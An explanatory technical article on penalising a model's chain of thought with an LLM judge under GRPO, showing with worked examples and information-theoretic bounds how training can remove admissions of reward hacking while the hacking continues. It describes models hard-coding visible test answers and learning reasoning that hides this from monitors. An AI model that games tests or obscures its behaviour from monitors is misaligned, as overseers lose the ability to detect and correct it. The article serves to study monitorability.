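# Penalising a model's reasoning with an LLM judge during training: when the text changes and the behaviour does not

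## Reasoning text, GRPO and the judge's penalty

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually the grader scores only the answer, but a developer can also have a second language model read the reasoning and lower the score when it looks bad, for example when it contains a plan to cheat. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that this kind of penalty can hide a model's intent to misbehave without ending the misbehaviour. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists this result among the risks of penalising reasoning.

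*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the reasoning that the penalty acts on. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on short Python exercises. One exercise asks for a function that finds x and y satisfying ax + by = n, and the prompt shows two tests that the code must pass. The model's reasoning begins with the extended Euclidean algorithm, the textbook method. Then the model proposes, "for simplicity", to hard-code the solutions to the two cases, and it writes two if-statements, each returning the answer that one of the visible tests expects. The code passes both visible tests but fails a third, which the researchers kept out of the prompt and the reward.

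A second model was given the prompt and the reasoning, but not the code. It found the sentence about hard-coding and classified the response as hacking. The code earned +1 for passing the visible tests, and the classification subtracted 1, a penalty for the sentence rather than for the code. The run also rewarded reasoning that makes the output easy to predict, and the researchers attribute the model's open statement of its plan to that reward.

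The *reasoning text*, which most papers call the chain of thought, is what the model writes before its final output. The *output* is the answer, code or action that follows. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a prompt, including both the reasoning text and the output. Anwar and colleagues had the model put the two parts in separate tags so that a program could separate them and pass on only the reasoning text.

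The hard-coded function is a *reward hack*, an output that earns reward through a flaw in the grading without doing the intended task. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give a definition that a program can check. They pair each flawed reward with a true reward that implements the intended task, and they count an output as a hack when the flawed reward exceeds the true one. Here the flawed reward is 1 and the true reward, which also requires the third test, is 0. Researchers need a *held-out test* like this one, which plays no part in the flawed reward, to count hacks.

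The count is somewhat rough, because a genuine attempt with a bug can also pass two tests and fail a third, and is then counted as a hack. Yan and Hewitt's control models, trained on the true reward, still met the definition on 11 to 15% of coding problems, presumably through ordinary error. A hacking rate is therefore most informative when compared with the rate of a model that was not rewarded for hacking.

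A *monitor* is any system that reads reasoning text, outputs or a model's internal activations to detect misbehaviour. A *judge* is a language model whose verdict on a text is part of the training reward. The second model in the example was both a monitor and a judge.

### How GRPO turns rewards into changes in the model

That experiment, like much of the work on this subject, uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that uses fewer computing resources. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point. GRPO drops that network and compares the model's attempts with one another.

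A training step starts with a prompt. The trainer samples a group of G rollouts for it from the current model; Shao and colleagues drew 64 for each question, Anwar and colleagues 16. The grader then gives each rollout a reward, *r*. From these the trainer computes each rollout's *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread. If the reward is above the average, the advantage is positive, and the trainer changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of the rollout's tokens (the words and word-pieces the model writes); if it is below the average, the trainer lowers their probability.

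In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) use eight attempts at one maths problem to explain the comparison. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. If two are right, with reward 1, and six are wrong, with reward 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rare successes and rare failures both get a strong push, since a single right attempt among eight would have an advantage of +2.65 and a single wrong one −2.65.

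The trainer assigns the rollout's single advantage to every token in it and doesn't record which part earned the reward. A correct answer therefore raises the probability of all the reasoning before it, including detours. A bad mark for one sentence likewise lowers the probability of every other sentence in the rollout and of the code at the end. The trainer needs many groups to separate the tokens that regularly accompany high reward from those that merely happened to be there.

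Shao and colleagues also describe a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and the later ones. Anwar and colleagues instead use a judge that gives one verdict on the whole reasoning text, and that verdict goes into the rollout's single reward.

GRPO limits how fast and how far the model moves in two ways. For each token, the trainer takes the ratio of the new probability to the probability under the model that produced the rollout, and the objective offers no further gain once that ratio has moved past a set margin (20% in Anwar and colleagues' runs). In Shao and colleagues' formulation, a separate term penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. Neither limit affects which rollouts score higher than others.

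Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves this step out, and so do Yan and Hewitt, who only subtract the mean. Bay and Yearick prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, a prompt's update under standard GRPO equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two averages, the average direction that favours the successful rollouts minus the average direction that favours the failed ones. The update is largest when the group splits evenly and is zero when it is unanimous. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared, so lopsided groups count for less. Unanimous groups are common. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight.

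### Adding the penalty

With a judge in the loop, the reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{task}}(\text{output}) - \lambda \, s(\text{reasoning text})$$

Here *s* is the suspicion score the judge gives the reasoning text, say from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight the developer gives that score. The task reward depends only on the output and the penalty only on the reasoning text, but the algorithm optimises their sum.

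Anwar and colleagues' reward fits this form. Their judge adds 1 to the reward when it detects no hacking and subtracts 1 when it does, while the task reward is 1 or 0. The difference of 2 between the verdicts amounts to λ = 2, since GRPO subtracts the mean reward and so cancels any constant added to every reward. The verdict can therefore change the reward by twice as much as the tests can. A rollout with no reasoning text receives 0.5 in place of a verdict, which is worse than a clean verdict but much better than a bad one.

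The judge's instructions determine what *s* measures. In the Python experiment, the judge, which also ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had three criteria, all concerning what the model wrote about its code: whether the reasoning stated that outputs were hard-coded, whether it described the solution as specific to the tests, and whether it outlined a general solution.

The penalty weight λ has less influence than one might expect because of the contested division by the group's standard deviation. If all sixteen rollouts in a group pass the visible tests, the task reward alone produces no update. If the judge then penalises one of them, that rollout has an advantage of −3.87 and the other fifteen have +0.26 each, whatever the value of λ, because λ scales the numerator and the standard deviation equally. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the advantages are −0.94λ and +0.06λ, so the weight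 still matters. Groups like this should become frequent once a model has found a dependable way to pass the tests, whether honest or not. Within them, only the judge's verdict on the reasoning text distinguishes one rollout from another, so it determines the whole update.

One reason a developer might want such a penalty is that tests miss things. Two visible tests cannot distinguish a general function from a pair of if-statements, but the model's reasoning may reveal the plan in a sentence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the large AI laboratories, notes that models which exploit flaws in their rewards often write openly that they are doing so. The penalty is most tempting where good tests are hard to find. Another of Anwar and colleagues' tasks has the model translate mathematical statements into Lean,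 a language for computer-checked proofs. The compiler can confirm that the translation is well formed, but it also accepts a trivial statement unrelated to the original, and no check of the meaning is both easy and fully reliable. A judge that reads the reasoning looks like a way to catch such translations.

The other reason is presentation. If users can see the reasoning, a company has grounds to want it free of offensive or embarrassing passages. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* adds that legal pressure might push developers to make sure no incriminating reasoning stays visible. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing reasoning to users, partly because doing so could create pressure to make it "look safe". Developers already routinely shape reasoning text in some ways. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models to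 keep to one language while reasoning.

A developer who wants presentable reasoning text succeeds once the text changes, but one who wants to stop a hack gains nothing until the output changes too. The penalty term is the same in both cases and falls to zero when the judge stops flagging the text.

Grading the reasoning is not necessarily a mistake. Korbak and colleagues warn that it may make reasoning text a less faithful guide to how a model reaches its decisions, but they also think it could lead models to reason in safer ways and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They leave open whether these benefits outweigh that risk.

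### Watching and training

A monitor need not affect the reward. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated system that reads a model's reasoning text and flags whatever looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or have someone review it more closely, without changing the model's parameters.

Anwar and colleagues' Python runs include both arrangements. In another of their printed examples, the exercise is to build a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, from a list and a string. The model writes that it has only two specific cases to handle and can hard-code the results, and does so. The same monitor with the same instructions flagged the rollout, but in this run the researchers only logged the verdict, so the rollout kept its full task reward of 1. If that reward was above the group's average, training would have made both the hack and the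 frank reasoning before it more likely.

Reasoning text can be informative roughly because it isn't rewarded directly. Korbak and colleagues say that when only the output earns reward, the reasoning faces no pressure except to help reach a rewarded answer, so it can contain things that the model would lose reward for putting in the output. With a judge's penalty, the model can lose reward for putting them in the reasoning too. Monitoring without a penalty also applies some pressure, because a developer who reads the monitor's log, repairs the training environment and trains again is selecting, across runs, for whatever the monitor missed. But that pressure is slow and indirect, whereas a judge in the reward acts at every training step.

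A developer who penalises reasoning risks losing *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the output is a hack, from the reasoning text. Raw accuracy is a poor measure of monitorability. If a model hacks on nine attempts in ten, a monitor that always answers "hack" is right 90% of the time without reading the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues therefore define an uplift, the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. If the model hacks at that 90% rate on every prompt, the uplift cannot exceed ten percentage points.

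*Obfuscation* occurs when reasoning text no longer reveals a behaviour that continues. The term applies even if the model does not plan to conceal anything. GRPO raises the probability of whatever text accompanied high reward, and that alone can make reasoning that leaves out the hack common. To identify obfuscation, someone has to check the output and confirm that the behaviour continues.

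## Why the reward can favour acceptable reasoning over changed behaviour

A model that hacks and admits it in its reasoning can avoid the judge's penalty either by not hacking or by not admitting it. GRPO treats both the same way, and which one it reinforces depends on the other rollouts' rewards in the group. The small example below shows this with illustrative numbers that don't come from an experiment.

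Suppose a coding exercise gives a task reward of 1 when the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise. The judge subtracts 0.5 when it flags the reasoning, and it never flags honest work. The trainer samples eight rollouts per prompt. Group A contains two honest solutions, two honest failures, three flagged hacks and one unflagged hack. Group B comes from a harder prompt, which the model never solves honestly. It contains five honest failures, two flagged hacks and one unflagged hack.

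| Rollout | Group A, penalty 0.5 | Group B, penalty 0.5 | Group B, penalty 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +1.12 (two rollouts) | none | none |
| Unflagged hack | +1.12 (one) | +2.12 (one) | +2.31 (one) |
| Flagged hack | −0.16 (three) | +0.71 (two) | −1.15 (two) |
| Honest failure | −1.44 (two) | −0.71 (five) | 0 (five) |

In Group A the mean reward is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is about 0.39, which gives the advantages in the table. Without the judge, all six rollouts that pass the tests would have had an advantage of +0.58. The penalty makes the advantage of the flagged hacks slightly negative, as the developer wanted. It also nearly doubles the advantage of the unflagged hack, which gets the same reward as an honest solution. No later step of the algorithm can distinguish them, because the algorithm receives only the reward.

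Since every token in a rollout gets the rollout's advantage, one can make a rough tally for the hack's code and for the sentence that admits to it. The hard-coded answers occur in all four hacks, with advantages that sum to +0.64. The admission occurs only in the three flagged hacks, where the sum is −0.48. So the trainer pushes the admission down and, on balance, pushes the code up. (The tally is rough because the probability of the code depends on the reasoning before it. What the model learns in this group is to write the hack after reasoning that doesn't mention it.)

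Group B is worse because its average reward is only 0.25. A flagged hack earns 0.5, which is still above average, so GRPO reinforces it. Raising the penalty to 1.5 fixes this by giving the flagged hack an advantage of −1.15, but it also increases the unflagged hack's advantage.

A penalty of λ discourages open hacking if it lowers a flagged hack's reward, 1 − λ, below the group's average. This happens when 1 − λ is less than the pass rate among the rollouts that the judge did not flag. In Group A, three of the five unflagged rollouts pass, so any penalty above 0.4 is enough. In Group B, only one of six passes, so the penalty has to exceed 0.83. The unflagged hack still earns the highest reward in the group, however large λ is. With a penalty of 3 in Group B, the honest failures would have an advantage of +0.38 and the unflagged hack would have +1.39.

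A very large penalty can become the main learning signal. *RLVP* (2026), which sets out design rules for penalties on specific actions, warns against this because the model then drifts into behaviour that incurs no penalty and accomplishes nothing.

Omitting the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would change the sizes of these advantages but not their signs or order. It would also give hard prompts less weight, as Bay and Yearick show.

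If training on Group B's prompt continues, the model may reach a point where all eight rollouts are unflagged hacks. Every reward is then 1, so every advantage is zero and learning on that prompt stops. An honest solution sampled at this stage would also earn 1 and have zero advantage, so training would not favour it over the hacks.

### What the example depends on

Several features of Group B produce this result. Hacks receive reward because they pass the visible tests. The model rarely succeeds honestly, so few honest solutions compete with hacks for reward. The model also produces at least an occasional unflagged hack, without which GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. Finally, the reward adds a term for the output to a term for the text, but has no term that compares the two, so a rollout can describe a general algorithm and then hard-code two answers without being penalised for the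 mismatch. Anwar and colleagues change this last feature by adding a reward for reasoning that predicts the output.

A flaw in the judge does no harm in training until the model happens to produce a response that exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model with GRPO against judges of its final answers. Some of these judges accepted empty or meaningless responses as correct. Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families of such responses that the researchers tracked. In control runs that started without extra examples of them, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

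Unflagged hacks are probably much easier to find by chance than those strings were. Models do not narrate everything they do, so they do not have to discover how to give a hack a short or vague explanation. One of the environments that Anwar and colleagues built comes close to Group B. They kept only the hardest problems from a mathematics collection and let the checker accept any negative number as correct, so the model could hack it without doing any working. When the reward included a judge's verdict, the model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a hacked answer.

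### Why no plan to deceive is needed

Sampling a model repeatedly from one prompt produces varied text. Some attempts include an admission that the answers will be hard-coded, and others go straight to the code. If the judge lowers the reward only for attempts with the admission, GRPO makes attempts without it more common, and after enough groups the admission disappears. Selection among varied attempts is enough to produce this result, regardless of the model's goals or whether it has any representation of a judge.

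When a model hard-codes without stating that decision in its reasoning text, it has to make the decision in its internal activations, perhaps only while writing the code. This doesn't by itself mean that the model intends to hide the decision.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what drives AI systems, states that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal computations led to rewarded behaviour. Such a computation can be as narrow as a tendency to close a bracket after opening one, and it need not belong to any coherent goal. A narrow habit of leaving test cases out of the reasoning would fit the judge's reward, as would a drive to obtain reward combined with knowledge that a judge reads the text, or a long-term aim that the model can pursue only if its developers keep it in use.

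All of these explanations would produce the same rollouts in Group B and therefore the same advantages, so obfuscated reasoning is poor evidence either way about whether a model schemes. According to the essay, which explanation holds depends on what it calls implicit priors, which include the habits a model acquired in pretraining and the relative simplicity of different motivations. The difference matters outside the training environment. A habit tied to small coding exercises might well not carry over to other tasks, whereas a model that seeks reward would be expected to look for whatever the next grader misses.

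### When the penalty does change behaviour

Lowering the probability of a flagged hack raises the probability of other outputs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that when training pushes down a sampled token, the scores of the alternatives rise in proportion to how likely each already was. A penalty therefore mostly promotes what the model would otherwise have written.

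Penalising wrong answers can be enough to improve a model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its wrong answers, lowering their probability and never directly reinforcing a correct one. Its single-attempt accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. Correct answers were already within the model's range, since before this training it could solve 96.9% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

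Their penalty applied to wrong answers, though. If probability moved from one wrong answer to another, the trainer would penalise the new one as soon as the model sampled it, and this would repeat until the probability moved to a right answer. A judge of reasoning text instead penalises the model for admitting to a hack, so probability can move to a hack the judge doesn't flag and stay there.

Other analyses suggest that the probability shifts even more strongly towards the most likely alternatives. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few options hold nearly all the probability, most of what a negative update removes from one of them goes to the rest of those few. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that the most probable candidates receive a disproportionate share. On an easy exercise, the most likely alternative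 to an openly hard-coded answer may be the textbook algorithm, but on Group B's prompt it isn't, because the model does not know how to solve the problem.

Suppose the judge had caught all four hacks in Group A. With a penalty of 0.5, the honest solutions have an advantage of +1.41, the hacks 0 and the failures −1.41. With a penalty of 1, the honest solutions have +1.73, and the hacks and failures have −0.58. With either penalty, GRPO reinforces only the honest solutions, as the developer hoped.

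This can work even if some unflagged hacks occur. If honest solutions are a hundred times as common, they receive about a hundred times as many positive updates. But the advantage per rollout is the same for both, so nothing in the reward eliminates the rare hacks. Training also mixes prompts, and a habit that earns reward on hard prompts could carry over to easy ones, since the same parameters produce the responses to both.

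*RLVP* recommends pairing a penalty with a credit for the compliant behaviour, so that the model has something to move towards. In its experiments, removing the credit made learning slower and less stable. It also requires that the model can already reach the compliant behaviour and cannot game the credit's target. The second requirement is hard to meet when a judge scores reasoning text. If the judge gives credit for outlining a general solution, the model can earn that credit and still hard-code the answers.

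The penalty can also change behaviour when the model cannot carry out the hack without reasoning that reveals it. Copying two expected values out of a prompt requires almost no reasoning, but working out how to alter a complicated test system might require many written steps. If the judge recognised those steps however they were worded, GRPO would have no unflagged hack to reinforce.

A model's reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer even when the model needs to reason to reach that answer, so a hack on a difficult task is not necessarily visible. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from tests that involved no judge's penalty. The tests compared how often models correctly diagnosed difficult medical cases with and without a given patient attribute in the prompt. To make sure the reasoning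 was necessary, they used only cases where a model answering directly had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

This happens because a task can require reasoning without requiring it for the part being monitored. A model may need many lines to convert laboratory values but only a single step to take the patient's age into account. It may need long reasoning to write a working program but none to decide to treat the visible tests as special cases. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish several levels of necessity. They expect reasoning to become reliably monitorable only where the monitored property itself takes many consecutive steps of computation. They do not extend this expectation to models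 whose training puts direct pressure on the reasoning, as a judge's penalty does.

### The pull towards the starting model

The penalty for drifting away from the starting model, where a developer uses one, equals a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that maximises reward minus this penalty:

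$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of rollout *y*, r(y) is the rollout's reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another gains nothing, so any difference in their rewards must exactly balance the difference in drift penalty.

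Two rollouts with equal reward therefore keep the ratio they started with. If the proportions in Group A are the starting model's probabilities and β is 0.1, the optimum without a judge is one-third honest solutions and two-thirds hacks. With the penalty of 0.5, it is about 66% honest solutions, 33% unflagged hacks and less than 1% flagged hacks. The penalty has changed behaviour, halving the hacking rate compared with training without it. But the judge's flags have fallen from 37.5% of rollouts to under 1%, so a developer who relied on them would think the problem solved. In Group B the optimum is about 99% unflagged hacks. Adding honest solutions at a starting rate of one in a thousand attempts would hardly change this, because unflagged hacks would start 125 times as common as honest solutions and remain so.

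The formula also shows that it is hard to preserve frank reasoning with a KL penalty. The ratio of flagged to unflagged hacks shrinks by a factor of exp(λ/β), which is 148 in this example. Raising β to 1 would reduce the factor to 1.6, but 45% of rollouts in Group B would still be honest failures, because the KL penalty limits all learning. A strong KL penalty also preserves the starting model's reasoning style, so if that model seldom explained its hacks, the trained model would seldom explain them either.

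Something similar can happen without an explicit KL term. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and certain regularity conditions hold, this family of training methods converges to the fully rewarded model closest to the starting one. The example meets the reward condition if the penalty is exactly 1. The closest model is then the starting model with all unrewarded rollouts filtered out, which in Group A leaves two honest solutions for every unflagged hack. Real training may not preserve this ratio exactly. *Beyond the Sampled Token* finds that positive updates favour options that are already common, which would help honest solutions in Group A and hacks wherever they are initially more common.

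A strong KL penalty can keep a model honest if the starting model was honest. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model that had learned from labels of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. The detector was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the KL coefficient β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and at 0.001 they all followed nearly the same template. The parallel with a judge of reasoning text is partial, because the probe read activations and the lies were in the answers.

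Developers may not be willing to use that much restraint. Cundy and Gleave doubt it is practical for the largest models, because reasoning training uses smaller and smaller values of β. Zhu and colleagues report that developers often set the coefficient very low or remove it, and that models perform better as a result.

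## When reasoning text carries information about behaviour

When a model learns to leave hard-coding out of its reasoning, people who read that reasoning lose information. Anwar and colleagues use information theory to work out how much a reader could have learned from it. Their analysis has four quantities: the prompt X, the reasoning text Z, the output O, and the property Y that someone wants to monitor, such as whether the code is a hack. It assumes a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one quantity can influence another:

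$$X \to Z, \qquad (X, Z) \to O, \qquad (X, O) \to Y$$

The model writes its reasoning after reading the prompt, and writes the output after reading both. The property depends only on the prompt and the output, so the reasoning can affect it only through the output. Two rollouts with the same prompt and the same code are therefore equally likely to count as hacks, even if their reasoning differs. This fits the Python exercises, where running the tests shows whether the code is a hack.

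The direct arrow from X to O means the model can copy expected values from the prompt while writing the code, even if its reasoning never mentioned them. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) compares this fully connected structure with simpler ones. In a causal chain, the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning. In a common-cause structure, the prompt produces both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes real models as most likely mixing reasoning with after-the-fact explanation. Anwar and colleagues' graph allows all of these cases, because an arrow shows only a possible influence.

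### How much the text can help

The uplift δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains from the reasoning. This monitor has access to the model's exact probabilities. Given a prompt and a reasoning text, it calculates how likely the property is by averaging over every output the model might write next, weighted by probability. It then picks the more likely label.

What limits δ is the conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X), the amount by which reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a yes-or-no question with even odds has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty. Anwar and colleagues prove that

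$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

If the text carries 0.02 nats of information about hacking, the bound is √0.04, or 0.2, so reading the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points of accuracy, however capable the monitor is.

The proof compares the probabilities of the labels before and after the monitor reads the text. An ideal monitor's accuracy is the probability of the most likely label, which cannot rise by more than the total change in the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits this total change to at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The average of that divergence over prompts and texts is the mutual information.

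The bound can be halved. Probabilities sum to 1, so any gain for one label is a loss for the others, and the most likely label can gain at most half the total change. The limit for 0.02 nats is then 10 points. A simple case comes very close to this limit. Suppose half the rollouts are hacks, and the text comes in two kinds, each of which points to the right label 60% of the time. The text then carries 0.0201 nats, and δ is exactly 10 points.

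A monitor needs far more information for high accuracy than for moderate accuracy. For a property that is present half the time, Anwar and colleagues calculate that a monitor needs at least 0.119 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99% (a bit is 0.69 nats). Going from 90% to 99% takes almost as much additional information as going from 70% to 90%.

The next table shows how a penalty can remove information about behaviour from the reasoning text. The numbers are illustrative and cover 100 rollouts on one prompt, before and after training with a judge that penalises admissions of hard-coding.

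| Reasoning text | Hacks | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an admission | 40 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Describes a general method | 10 → 50 | 50 → 50 |

Before training, a reader who treats every admission as a hack and everything else as honest is right 90 times out of 100, compared with 50 for someone who sees only the prompt. The text carries 0.42 nats of information about whether a solution is a hack. After training, hacks and honest solutions come with the same text, so it carries no information and the reader can only guess. The judge's flags have fallen from 40 to zero, but there are still 50 hacks.

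Reasoning texts can differ and still carry no information about whether the model hacked. If the reasoning mentions the test cases in a fifth of hacks and a fifth of honest solutions, that mention doesn't help predict which solutions are hacks.

The information can also be zero without obfuscation. If the training had turned all 50 hacks into honest solutions, the information would be zero because there would be no uncertainty left about Y. It would also be zero for a model that always hacks and always admits it, since an ideal monitor could give the right answer from the prompt alone. One of Anwar and colleagues' models, trained without a judge's penalty, came close to this. It hacked 96% of the time, and the monitor that read its reasoning was right 92% of the time, slightly less often than a monitor that always answered "hack" would have been.

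δ can also understate the information in the text, because it counts only correct labels. Suppose a model hacks on 90% of rollouts overall, on 80% of those with one kind of text and on all of those with another, equally common kind. The text carries 0.075 nats of information about whether the model hacks, but the best guess is "hack" either way, so δ is zero. The text would still help someone choose which rollouts to check by hand. δ is also small when misbehaviour is rare, even if the text is fully informative. If one rollout in a thousand is a hack and the reasoning reveals every one of them, accuracy rises only from 99.9% to 100%. For rare behaviour, it is more useful to know what share of hacks a monitor catches and how many honest rollouts it flags.

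### Text that predicts the output but not the hack

Developers often don't know in advance which property they will need to monitor. They might instead ask how much the reasoning reveals about the output in general, which is I(O;Z|X). Under the assumed graph, this quantity splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{I(O;Z \mid X)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(Y;Z \mid X)}_{\text{property}} + \underbrace{I(O;Z \mid X, Y)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

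I(Y;Z|X) is the information the text carries about the monitored property, and I(O;Z|X,Y) is everything else it carries about the output. The split is valid because someone who already has the prompt and the output learns nothing more about Y from the reasoning. Neither part can be negative, so if the text carries no information about the output, it carries none about hacking, and δ is zero. Monitoring can therefore help only if the reasoning carries some information about the output.

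Information about the output isn't sufficient to reveal hacking, because it may all concern something else. For example, a model's reasoning might always correctly state whether its code will have comments, while half the commented programs and half the uncommented ones are hacks. If the two styles are equally common, the text carries at least 0.69 nats of information about the output and none about hacking. A reader who checked whether the model did what it said it would do would find no fault with any rollout.

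As Anwar and colleagues point out, when a task requires reasoning text, the text must carry information about the output, but not necessarily about the hack. Such a task therefore meets the necessary condition but not a sufficient one. The text can also carry information about the output when the task doesn't require reasoning, for example by quoting part of the answer.

Some properties are easier to read from reasoning than others. Anwar and colleagues show that an ideal monitor of the output can beat an ideal monitor of the reasoning by at most √(2 I(Y;O|X,Z)). This bound is large only if the reasoning leaves several outputs open and the property differs among them. The reasoning will often settle whether a program uses an outside library. But even if the reasoning sets out a correct algorithm, whether the program overflows its stack may depend on a detail the model chooses later, such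 as how it passes a large matrix to a function. A model may decide to hard-code in its reasoning, as the model that proposed it "for simplicity" did, or only while writing the code.

### Two errors of a real monitor

A real monitor, usually another language model with written instructions, doesn't know the model's probabilities. In effect it has to estimate which output will follow the reasoning and whether such an output has the property. Anwar and colleagues write these estimates as q(O|X,Z) and v(Y|X,O), and the true probabilities as π(O|X,Z) and g(Y|X,O). They prove that the monitor's overall error ε, the average KL divergence between the ideal monitor's probabilities and its own, satisfies

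$$\varepsilon \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(O \mid X,Z) \,\|\, q(O \mid X,Z))\big]}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g(Y \mid X,O) \,\|\, v(Y \mid X,O))\big]}_{\text{elicitation error}}$$

and that its accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε).

Suppose a model tends to hard-code after writing a certain kind of vague plan. A monitor that reads such a plan and predicts a general function has an *information gap*, because it misreads what the text implies about the output. Another monitor might predict the hard-coded if-statements but accept them as sensible handling of special cases. This is an *elicitation error*, because the monitor misjudges the property despite predicting the output correctly.

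The two errors need different remedies. Sharper instructions about what counts as a hack would do little to help the monitor that predicts a general function. A developer would need to give it examples of this model's reasoning paired with the outputs that followed, or replace it with a monitor that more closely resembles the model. If that monitor is the model itself, the information gap is zero by definition. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to write coded reasoning is its own best monitor. When the output is already available, however, closing the gap gains little over judging the output directly.

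The monitor that accepts the if-statements would still accept them no matter how well it predicted the code. The remedies for elicitation error are a more capable monitor, more computation per verdict, or a better way to elicit the intended judgement. A clearer definition of the property may also help.

The inequality is more useful for diagnosing a bad monitor than for predicting how well a monitor will perform. The information gap includes everything the monitor wrongly expects about the output, even variable names and comments, so it can be very large for a monitor that is always right about hacking.

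Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, because these models are still poor at reasoning in a code that others cannot read. They point out that misleading rationalisations can distract monitors, and that instructions planted in the text can hijack them. But an information gap can also arise when the reasoning is in plain language. In the follow-up by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), *Monitorability Is Trainable*, one model often described a general solution and then hard-coded the tests. A monitor could learn to treat such descriptions as a warning if they came mostly with hacks. If they were equally common before honest solutions, they would carry no information about hacking, and reading them could not help any monitor. The only remedy then is to change how the model writes its reasoning, which is the purpose of the mutual-information reward in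 both papers.

Readable reasoning can still be useless for monitoring if it leaves out the hack. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning separately for legibility (how easily a person can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 all scored above 99% on legibility. Those scores are some evidence against coded reasoning, but they don't measure how much the text omits.

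The information a text provides also depends on who reads it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures *usable information*, which is how much a text can improve the decisions of a given class of readers. A text in French may be full of information in the ordinary sense but have no usable information for readers who know only English.

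Usable information also explains why reading the reasoning can work better than reading the output. In the assumed graph, an ideal monitor of the output is never worse than an ideal monitor of the reasoning, because the property depends on the output. But a real monitor may notice one sentence about hard-coding much more easily than hard-coding in a long program. Developers usually have the output as well, so improving on a monitor that sees only the prompt is a weak test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls for developers to publish the improvement over a monitor that sees the model's actions.

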